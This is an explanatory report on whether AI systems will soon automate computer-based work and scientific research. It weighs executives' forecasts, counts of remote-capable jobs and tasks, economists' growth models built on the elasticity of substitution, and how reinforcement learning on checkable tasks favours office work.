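# Automating computer-based work, including scientific research

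## The claim and its premises

Computer-based work is work whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, so a person could do it from anywhere with a connection. Bookkeeping, programming, translation and contract drafting mostly fit this description, and many writers call it remote work. For decades, software took over only the parts that a programmer could spell out in advance as rules. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and other data, loosened that restriction by letting users describe a task in ordinary language and get back a draft, an analysis or a running program. Some researchers and company leaders now argue that within a few years such systems will be able to do anything people do on a computer, and some of them extend the argument to scientific research.

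Shane Legg, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave a well-known version of the claim in a podcast interview with Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). His rule of thumb was that if someone can "do the job remotely over the internet, just using a laptop", with nothing beyond a keyboard, screen, camera, speaker and microphone, then it is probably cognitive work, and "advanced AI will be able to operate in that space to some extent". He made an exception for work in which people value the particular person behind it, such as an influencer's, and he thought plumbers were relatively safe for the time being.

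The press dropped some of the hedging. The American Bazaar reported a "blunt forecast" that remote jobs as they now exist could end, and said Legg called such jobs "particularly vulnerable". That phrase is not in the interview's transcript, and it is much stronger than "to some extent".

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, gave a date for the claim in a Financial Times interview in February 2026, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. He predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. Many people took this as a forecast about jobs. Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months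 before they were "out of luck".

In June 2026 an interviewer read the sentence back to Suleyman in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. Suleyman answered that he had said "tasks", which are only the components of a job. AI would take over emails, slide decks and other routine work, he said, and people would spend more of their time on judgement. He had indeed said "tasks", but his answer also narrowed the claim, because "most, if not all, professional tasks" must include a fair amount of the judgement he now left to people. He did not rule out the automation of whole jobs, and said that over a few years, a decade or two decades, AI would automate "more and more of this work, tasks, jobs, roles".

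### The argument in steps

Neither Legg nor Suleyman set out a formal argument. What their claim needs, with research added as a special case, is roughly this:

1. Computer-based work consists of receiving and sending digital information, so whatever does it needs no body.
2. AI systems will soon do any such work as well as a competent person.
3. These systems will be cheap enough, and organisations will trust them enough, to put them to use.

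   *So AI systems will soon automate computer-based work.*

4. Research is computer-based work.

   *So AI systems will soon automate research too.*

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. A remote employee already reaches colleagues only through text, sound and moving images, so a system with the same channels could in principle deliver everything the employer received before. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes this in its definition of "powerful AI". Such a system has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually" and no physical body, though it can give people directions, order materials and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. The premise does not address where a remote worker's knowledge comes from. An account manager may use in a video call what she learned on a factory visit or from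 ten years of gossip about the client. An AI system has to get that knowledge from data or do without it, and any failure that results from lacking it is a failure of competence, which premise 2 covers.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Amodei supports it with scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He argues that if this trend continues, which he grants is not certain, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Suleyman argued the same way on Decoder, saying that over 15 years developers have applied about a trillion times more computation to essentially the same general-purpose approach, and that this approach has worked for audio, images, text and code.

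The interviewer, who has a background in law, objected that code is a special case because running a program shows at once whether it works, while no judge validates legal writing that way. Programming is full of verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check easily and reliably, and developers can train a system on millions of such checks. Suleyman replied that programming also has qualities no automatic test captures, such as whether the finished app is the one the customer wanted. He added that chatbots have reached human level in conversation, which has no automatic test at all. As evidence, he said that his AI assistant's daily briefing is better than his chief of staff's, and that hundreds of millions of people turn to chatbots for advice. That popularity shows that people find the advice useful, which is a lower bar than matching a good professional. Suleyman is right that systems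 can improve a great deal without an automatic check, but how far they can improve that way is still an open question.

It also matters whom the system has to equal. Legg's term "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means an AI agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. In his proposed test, the system first has to match typical human performance on every task in a large battery. A team then gets a month or two, with full access to the system's internals, to find an ordinary cognitive task at which it fails. This is a demanding test of breadth, but it is the wrong test for premise 2. A typical person cannot draft a merger agreement or audit a bank, so a system could pass and still be a poor lawyer. A system could also have expert knowledge but lack an ordinary ability. It may know more law than any partner in a firm and yet be unable to pick up the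 firm's habits over its first six months. Legg named that ability, continual learning, as a weakness of the systems of late 2025, and said he saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing it.

Premise 3 combines price and trust, and one condition could be met without the other. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. That would make competent labour abundant, but hospitals and banks would still have to work out how to supervise it. *Building AI Research Fleets*, a forum essay on automating science, calls this problem "institutional overhang", meaning that capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to organise work around the systems' weaknesses, much as factories had to invent new management and quality control before they could benefit from assembly lines. Price can also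 cause delay. Legg expects that robots will be able to do plumbing for quite a while before they are cheaper than plumbers. A similar lag could also occur in computer-based work, although software is much cheaper to copy than robots are.

The clearest defence of premise 4 covers a narrow case. In "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner answers the objection that AI will struggle to automate everything by arguing that it need only automate AI research. He says that AI researchers read the literature, think of questions, run experiments in code, interpret the results and start again, and that this work "can be done fully virtually". He contrasts this with biology, which might require a great deal of laboratory work and experiments on people. Amodei's definition partly addresses this difficulty, since it allows a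 system to direct experiments that people or existing machines carry out. But Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system, as when an experiment has to wait for a cell culture to grow.

The step from office work to research also depends on premise 2 applying to *any* computer-based work. If a proponent weakens this to *most* computer-based work, as Suleyman did, the conclusion about research no longer follows even if premise 4 is true, because research might be among the exceptions. Someone who holds the weaker premise needs separate evidence about research.

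### Loose wording in the claim

In conversation, people shorten the argument to the slogan that anything done on a computer can be automated soon. Those who accept it often have a different claim in mind from those who reject it.

"Anything" may mean most tasks or every task. A task is one activity with a result, such as reconciling an account or answering a complaint. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person holds. If AI systems do 36 hours of the work in a 40-hour-a-week job, ten such jobs leave 40 hours of human work, enough for one person if the employer can pool the leftovers. If demand for the output then grows tenfold, all ten people keep their jobs. If the systems do all 40 hours' work, nobody keeps their job, however much demand grows. Much of the optimism about employment therefore depends on the gap between 90 and 100 per cent. Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting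 that doomers are wrong about AI* summarises a common form of that optimism, which is that the "last mile" of work, meaning judgement, context and the messy parts, will stay human for some time. Lorica (2026), an interview with Neil Thompson of MIT, gives the order of events in its title, *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*.

AI can also help with a task without automating it. Full automation means that an AI system does the whole task by itself, at acceptable quality and cost. If a person writes the instructions, corrects the draft and files the result, the system has only assisted. In Legg's example of assistance, a company that once needed 100 software engineers may need 20 in a few years, working with advanced AI tools. Each remaining engineer gets five times as much done, and 80 people may lose their jobs even though software engineering has not been fully automated. Neither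 job losses nor stable employment is therefore good evidence of whether work has been fully automated.

Moving from assistance to full automation usually requires an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using software tools. A chatbot can write a reminder about an unpaid invoice when asked. An agent could find the overdue invoices in the accounting system, check them against the bank records, send the reminders, read the replies and refer any disputes over the amount to a person. Amodei describes this kind of system as AI that works on a task for hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would". Without an agent, a person has to carry the work from one step to the next, which is itself computer-based work.

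"Can be" may mean that automation is possible or that it actually happens. The usual terms are capability, what AI systems can do in a test, and deployment, what organisations use them for. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes AI capabilities seriously but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, although the jobs of the future will be radically different. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then (Mousicos, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, 2026). Bill Gates urges governments to reserve certain jobs for people whatever AI is able to do (IBTimes UK, *Bill Gates Calls for Governments, Not Tech Firms, To Decide Which Jobs*, 2026), which would deliberately widen the gap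 between capability and deployment.

The remaining term is "soon". Suleyman's forecast window ends in 2027, while other forecasts run to ten years or more. This report uses "medium term" to mean roughly the next two to ten years, counted from the end of 2026. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports that MIT researchers found AI performance improving broadly across many workplace tasks, without sudden shocks. If so, computer-based work may not become automatable all at once, and invoice processing could become automatable years before auditing.

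The weakest version of the claim that AI will automate computer-based work is that AI systems will be able to do most computer-based tasks within ten years. The strongest is that organisations will have handed all such tasks over to AI within two years. There is plenty of evidence for the weakest version, but it does little to support the strongest.

### Hard cases

The definition counts work as computer-based if it is done through a computer. This test is easy to apply but produces some odd results.

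A therapist who sees clients only on video calls has a computer-based job, since everything the client receives arrives through a screen and a speaker. On Decoder, Suleyman said therapy and emotional support were among the most popular uses of chatbots. The interviewer replied that summarising email and helping someone through a crisis are different tasks, and perhaps require different kinds of intelligence. Better systems could settle that disagreement, but not the question of what the client is paying for. If the client wants relief from anxiety, an AI system might provide it, and a trial could find out. If the client wants an hour of another person's attention, no AI system can provide it, however good the conversation. Legg's influencer is a less serious example of the same problem. Premise 1 holds for both jobs, but premise 2 fails for any client who wants a person.

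A manager whose day consists of online meetings also falls under the definition. Amodei's list of what powerful AI could do includes giving directions to people, so he would presumably consider most of this work within reach. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues instead that such predictions underrate what other people's jobs involve, and that a surge in output could create more coordination and decision-making. Both could be right about different meetings. Many meetings exist because a dozen people have to tell one another what they are doing, and if agents replace half of them, those meetings disappear without anyone having automated them. Others exist because somebody has to choose between two products and take responsibility for the choice, and more output means more of these choices.

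The rule that a lawyer must sign personally is a clearer example of an obstacle to automation. Research, drafting and correspondence all pass through a computer, and an AI system could easily produce an electronic signature. But the rule requires a named person who answers for the document, and the Decoder interviewer pointed out that a judge can send a lawyer to jail for getting it wrong. Signing therefore stays with a person, whatever the systems can do. How much work that leaves depends on what the lawyer does before signing. A lawyer who signs without reading can get through hundreds of documents a day, while one who checks every citation limits the speed of the whole process and may save little time. In the short run this obstacle is firmer than a technical one, but it is easier to remove by decision, because legislators could change the rule.

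A radiologist who reads scans at home for distant hospitals does entirely computer-based work, since she receives images and sends back reports. A colleague at a hospital may read the same images in the morning and guide a biopsy needle in the afternoon, and only the morning's tasks fall under the definition. Sorting whole occupations into "computer" and "not computer" would therefore be misleading, because jobs with the same title can include different tasks. Even the radiologist at home depends on someone positioning patients in a scanner, which is not computer-based work. An AI system that read each scan in a second would be idle for most of the day, because patients can't be scanned that quickly.

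## How much paid work is done on a computer, and what automating it would be worth

Most jobs, like a hospital radiologist's, mix tasks done on a computer with tasks that need a person in the room. Computer-based work can therefore be measured by counting either the jobs done entirely on a computer or the computer tasks in all jobs, and the two totals differ a good deal. Neither total is enough to work out what automation would be worth. That depends mainly on whether cheap computer work can make up for a shortage of everything else an economy needs.

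### Jobs and tasks

The best-known count comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, in which Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated how much of the US economy could carry on under lockdown in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations, partly through surveys of workers. From two of the surveys, they picked 15 signs that a job could not be done entirely from home, and they ruled out any occupation that showed at least one. For example, they ruled out an occupation if its average worker used email less than once a month, or if handling and moving objects was very important to the work. They then matched the remaining occupations to official figures on employment and pay.

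"How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?" estimates that 37 per cent of US jobs can be done entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46 per cent of all wages. They include nearly all jobs in computing, law and education, and almost none in construction or food preparation.

Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound, because the 15 signs rule out only work that is impossible at home, not work that would merely be awkward there. In a survey they cite, the median worker said they could feasibly do only 6 per cent of their job from home. The method also classifies some occupations oddly, counting childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home but not telephone operators or travel agents. The classification of teachers affects the total most. Schools were teaching online at the time, and the method counted 98 per cent of the country's 8.8 million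 teachers as able to work from home. Counting them as unable to do so would lower the 37 per cent figure by about six percentage points.

In a study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Matthew Barnett used the same database, O*NET, to examine the individual tasks that make up each occupation. He had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label every task as possible or impossible to do remotely, and checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labelled about 34 per cent of tasks as possible to do remotely. But only about 13 per cent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that category, and 18 per cent had all of their top three.

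Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, but not enough to make many jobs fully remote. If the tasks were scattered at random, fewer than one occupation in 200 would have five remote tasks out of five, and more than that do. Still, if occupations have roughly equal numbers of tasks, well over half of all remote tasks belong to jobs that also require some work in person.

Barnett suspects that his figure of 13 per cent is lower than Dingel and Neiman's 37 because the standards differed. In 2020 a video lesson or a doctor's video call was good enough because the alternative was nothing, whereas he wanted to know which tasks AI agents might take over in ordinary times. Dingel and Neiman also included a job unless they had a reason to exclude it, while Barnett required five favourable labels to include one. Finally, the 37 per cent is a share of jobs, but the 13 per cent is a share of occupations,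 so a job title with three million holders counts the same as one with three thousand.

The task count is the better starting point for automation, because employers can automate part of a job. The 13 per cent is closer to the share of occupations that a system without a body could take over almost completely. The 46 per cent of wages comes closest to measuring what the work is worth, although it uses the generous 2020 standards. All of these figures measure where a task can be done (premise 1), not whether an AI system can do it.

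*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, gives a much larger figure, putting 62.4 per cent of US workers in "cognitive" occupations in 2025. It counts whole occupational groups, including sales staff, doctors and nurses, so the larger figure doesn't show that remote work has grown. Dingel and Neiman found that only 28 per cent of sales jobs and 5 per cent of jobs for healthcare practitioners could be done from home. The working paper also has a much narrower measure, based on the tasks for which people actually use Anthropic's Claude at work, which made up about 14 per cent of all tasks in the economy by mid-2026. Roughly a third therefore remains a reasonable estimate for the share of tasks that can be done entirely on a computer.

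### From a third of tasks to a larger economy

If AI systems could do that whole third, how much more the economy would produce would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A building firm with ten bricklayers would gain little from hiring a thousandth architect, so the elasticity between the two is low. It would be higher if better designs let the firm build with fewer bricks, and so less bricklaying.

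Barnett illustrates the difference with two industries. Farming became much more productive but shrank to 1 or 2 per cent of US output, because people want only so much food. Textile production in Britain also became much more efficient during the Industrial Revolution, but it grew into a key part of the economy. When an input becomes abundant, its share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, in which case the scarce inputs limit output.

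To put numbers on this, Barnett uses a standard production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output:

Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

Y is total output, R is remote labour, N is all other labour, and A is the general level of technology. The weight a measures how much remote labour counts today, and Barnett sets it at 0.34, his figure for the share of tasks that are remote. The parameter r determines how easily the two kinds of labour can replace each other. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − r), so an elasticity of 0.5 means r = −1, and an elasticity of 10 means r = 0.9.

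With today's values of R, N and A set to 1, Y is also 1. If AI systems then multiply remote labour by 100, the human remote workers, 34 per cent of the workforce, lose that work. Barnett assumes that half of them move to other jobs. The share of the workforce in those other jobs then grows from 66 to 83 per cent, so N rises to 83/66, or about 1.26.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes:

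Y = 1/(0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26) = 1/(0.003 + 0.525) ≈ 1.9

With an elasticity of 10, R^r is 100^0.9, or about 63, and N^r is about 1.23:

Y = (0.34 × 63.1 + 0.66 × 1.23)^(1/0.9) = 22.3^(1.11) ≈ 31

So the same automation almost doubles the economy in one case and multiplies it by about 31 in the other. Barnett considers the second case more likely, and thinks a tenfold expansion is probable. Doubling over a decade requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, and growing tenfold requires more than 25 per cent. He also estimates that ten billion digital workers would need the equivalent of about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and thinks the world could have that much computing power in the early 2030s.

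Other elasticities give the following multiples of today's output, again with a = 0.34 and 100 times as much remote labour:

| Elasticity | No displaced worker finds other work | Half of displaced workers find other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 |
| 4 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 31 |

Output changes most as the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 2. It matters a great deal whether the elasticity is above or below 1, though the difference between 4 and 10 hardly matters. In the low cases, adding more AI also does little. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in remote labour gives 1.90 instead of 1.89, and no increase could push output past 1.91. Over two fifths of the gain at that elasticity comes from former office workers doing other jobs, which assumes that they can do them. In the high case, a thousandfold increase would make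 the economy about 300 times as large, which is a good reason not to take the formula literally so far from anything economists have observed between two kinds of labour.

### Is the elasticity really high?

Barnett's main evidence is the pandemic. Between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, roughly a third of US workers switched to working remotely, and output fell by about 9 per cent. Millions of people also stopped working, which could explain much of the fall. Barnett reasons that such a sudden switch should have reduced output far more if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes. When he fitted the production function to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, which he says readers should take "with a huge grain of salt".

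The move to remote work in 2020 changed where people worked but hardly changed the mix of tasks, so it doesn't show whether remote work can replace other work. To learn that, one would have to see how output changed when a firm hired one kind of worker instead of the other, such as a building firm hiring accountants instead of bricklayers. People who stocked shops and nursed patients that year mostly kept doing so in person. Dingel and Neiman wrote that spring that there were probably "important complementarities" between jobs that could be done at home and jobs that could not, meaning that each is worth less without the other.

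Barnett considers a version of this objection. Output may have held up because a large share of tasks could already be done remotely, and not because the elasticity is high. He replies that this would make little difference, since a larger remote share also means more work for AI to take over, but it would considerably change the size of the gain. If half of all tasks were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, the formula would give about three times today's output. That would still be an extraordinary increase, but far less than 31 times. Barnett also questions the statistics. Official figures may have counted a video appointment as equal to a clinic visit even if it was worse, in which case the real fall in output was larger.

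His second line of evidence uses skilled and unskilled labour in place of remote and non-remote labour, because economists have many estimates for them. A review of 682 estimates found mostly values between 1 and 3 and, after correcting for a tendency to publish low results, suggested a true value nearer 4. In the table above, any value in that range would mean a very large expansion. But skill is an imperfect stand-in for remote work, since surgeons are highly skilled and work in person, while call-centre staff need no degree and can work from anywhere. The estimates also come from much gentler changes in labour supply, as no country has multiplied its supply of graduates by 100 within a decade or two.

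Barnett uses food as a pessimistic limit, since hungry people can't replace it with housing or refrigerators. Economists often set the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods at about 0.5, and he doubts that remote work is harder to replace than food. Some prominent growth economists assume an even lower figure.

### Weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn the weakest-link idea into a model of the whole economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

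They have two reasons for choosing such a low number. The first is that studies of how easily machines replace labour usually find elasticities below 1 (an average of 0.3 in one review, and between 0.4 and 0.7 in two recent papers). When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. These estimates include both responses, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. The studies don't establish how much lower, so 0.3 is a choice.

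The second reason is that computing has become far more abundant without a lasting rise in the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. This is better evidence than the pandemic, because it shows what happened when an input actually became almost free. However, those computers needed people to operate them, and an AI agent would also do part of their work. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 but note that published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

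Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI did some tasks with *infinite* productivity. In Barnett's formula, when r is negative and R grows without limit, the term with R in it shrinks to nothing and only the other inputs count. If s is the share of GDP, or total output, that now goes to the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity, output becomes this many times larger:

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

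Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at 0.3. If all the work that someone could do remotely with a computer earns half of labour's income, it accounts for a third of GDP. Dingel and Neiman's figure of 46 per cent of wages gives a similar share, 31 per cent of GDP, because labour earns two thirds of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of this work would raise GDP by 18 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 per cent at 0.5. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

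The 18 per cent gain and the 31-fold expansion come from nearly the same formula and nearly the same share of work, so the difference in elasticity accounts for almost all of the gap between them. The 18 per cent figure also assumes that nothing else changes, so no displaced worker takes another job and nobody builds more machines. If half of the displaced workers find other work, the gain more than doubles, even at an elasticity of 0.3, as the first row of the table shows.

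In the model, the effects are much larger once automation spreads beyond the computer, but the last few tasks that people still do limit growth for a long time. With an elasticity of 0.3, if people had to keep doing 5 per cent of tasks, such as looking after a confused patient through the night, infinite productivity in the other 95 per cent would make the economy only about 3.6 times as large. Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI helping to produce new ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

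Those dates are less reliable than the argument behind them. To measure how much automation had already happened, the two economists asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share machines performed in each decade. From its answers, they calculate that across private business, machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

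Critics have mostly challenged the assumption that the future will resemble the data. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is a serious objection to the weak-link argument, because the cheaper office work becomes, the more a company could earn from a machine that does physical work such as laying bricks.

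Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers investors could increase much faster than the human population grows. This helps only with tasks that digital workers can do. If physical labour is the scarce input, adding digital workers would leave the economy in the top rows of the table. Another objection is that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI speeding up its own improvement. A further objection is that the data cover 40 years or more, so the last three to five years, when AI changed most, carry little weight. Coey admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

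Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses. The blogger expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones is willing to assume, so they disagree about premise 2 as much as about economics.

### What might happen within a decade

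Barnett asked what complete automation of remote work would be worth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT instead estimated how much AI would add within ten years. He put the gain at no more than 0.66 per cent in total over the decade, measured in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu's method uses Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of spending. Writing in Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6 per cent of US tasks within a decade, with an average gain of about 14 per cent on those tasks. Multiplying the two gives an overall productivity gain of roughly 0.66 per cent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his forecast for GDP somewhat higher, at 1.1 to 1.6 per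 cent over ten years.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. An online calculator, the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, sets out both groups of inputs next to those of Korinek and colleagues, who work with three scenarios for 2030:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
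|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which AI is worth using, or in use | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each (log points for Korinek) | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

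Each gain is roughly the product of the four numbers above it. A saving of 0.80 log points means the cost of a task falls by 55 per cent. The two 2024 estimates differ tenfold because Aghion and Bunel were more optimistic on every line, and the differences multiply.

Acemoglu's low figure is therefore weak evidence against Barnett's high one, because it assumes that AI saves about a quarter of the labour cost on one task in 20. For instance, Acemoglu thought at the time that AI would need to become much more reliable before it could help physicians with diagnosis. Someone who accepts premise 2 would reject his inputs but could still use his formula for small changes. Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate as the changes get larger.

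Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post that shares the paper's title, also objects that Acemoglu excludes gains from better science because they may take more than ten years to arrive. If large gains came in years 10 to 15, his estimate would be right for the ten years it covers but still mislead readers. The forum essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* adds that many other academic economists expect far larger gains than he does.

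Korinek and colleagues estimate that US GDP in 2030 would be 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than without AI, depending on the scenario. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports the corresponding GDP figures for January 2030 as $34.1, $36.3 and $44.4 trillion, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year.

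This estimate is higher than the weak-links calculation because the two papers make different assumptions, though Jones is an author of both. In the weak-links calculation, infinite productivity in all remote work adds 18 per cent to GDP. In the second paper, AI adds 32 per cent by doing half of all cognitive work. The second paper uses a higher elasticity, 0.5 instead of 0.3, and a broader definition of the work concerned. It also lets investors build more capital and displaced workers move to other occupations. The 18 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the most that automation could add, even for someone who believes in weak links.

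In all three scenarios, faster innovation contributes less than 1 per cent of labour productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. Moll has offered a public bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires fast automation across the whole economy, explosive progress in technology, firms willing to invest and customers able to buy. It also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI has made cheap. If they spend the savings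 on scarce land or another person's attention instead, those goods come to dominate the economy, as they do when the elasticity is below 1.

Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 per cent a year as a more reasonable baseline, which would roughly double the economy in 15 years. Barnett's pessimistic case, spread over the same 15 years, would add a little over 4 points a year to ordinary growth of about 2 per cent, for a total of about 6 per cent, which is above their baseline. The US could therefore have its fastest sustained growth in modern history even with a low elasticity, and only the tenfold expansions require a high one.

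AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far, and most firms use it lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. These findings are consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with a much larger effect that has barely begun. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios arises after 2027.

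## Why computer work might be automated before physical work, and what could hold it back

The growth forecasts differ partly because they assume different dates for premise 2, that AI systems will soon do any computer-based work as well as a competent person. Amodei and Suleyman support that premise mainly with the scaling trend, but the trend alone doesn't explain why AI would take over office work before plumbing. The way developers train AI systems helps explain this order, and also suggests where progress might slow down.

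### What makes computer work easier to automate

The simplest reason computer work might be automated before physical work is that it doesn't require robots. Replacing plumbers would take machines with hands, each of which costs money to build and repair, while a system that replaces a bookkeeper only needs access to the accounts.

Computer work also leaves records that developers can use as training data. Programmers have put huge amounts of code online, and some employers now record the work itself. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites reports that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents. But the existing records have gaps. For example, a company may have thousands of finished budgets on file with almost no record of how people made them.

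Computer work is also easier to practice than physical work. A developer can give a thousand copies of an agent the same faulty program to repair at once, but a thousand robots learning to fix leaks at the same time would each need their own leak. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that robotics developers have to go into a thousand homes to teach machines to fold laundry.

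Once a system has learned a skill, its developer can run as many copies as there are chips for. This makes up for very slow learning. Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as much from each example in training as people do, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

### Training on tasks with a checkable result

The remaining advantage of computer work is that a program can often check the result. From 2018 to 2023, developers improved language models mainly by training them to predict the next word in ever more text, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Automatic checking has become much more important since then because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked.

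Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, give an office example. The task is to take a file of raw sales data and make a pivot table, a kind of summary table, showing revenue by region. Training on it works roughly like this:

1. Engineers build an imitation of a spreadsheet program and load the sales file into it.
2. Someone writes the instruction and a grader, a small program that compares the model's table with a correct one. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that operates software through its screen, requires each grader to give 0 to the untouched starting point and 1 to a correctly finished example.
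3. The model attempts the task, say 64 times, each time in a fresh copy of the program. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
4. The grader scores every attempt.
5. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
6. The model moves on to other tasks and comes back to this one later. Once it succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one.

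In a simple version of step 5, the weight of each attempt is its score minus the average score of the group. If 4 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.0625, so each success has a weight of about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06. If all 64 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. This is why several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already completes at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

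Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to automating computer-based work. Each training task costs roughly $200 to $2,000 to write, and the computing power to train on it costs $2,400 by one estimate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that 43.9 per cent of the nearly 18,000 tasks in O\*NET need a body, which leaves about 10,000. If each of those required a thousand training tasks at $1,000 apiece, writing them all would cost $10 billion, and the computing power another $24 billion. The figure of a thousand training tasks is a guess, but even ten times the total cost would be small next to US wages for jobs that people can do from home. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts those wages at $7.4 trillion a year.

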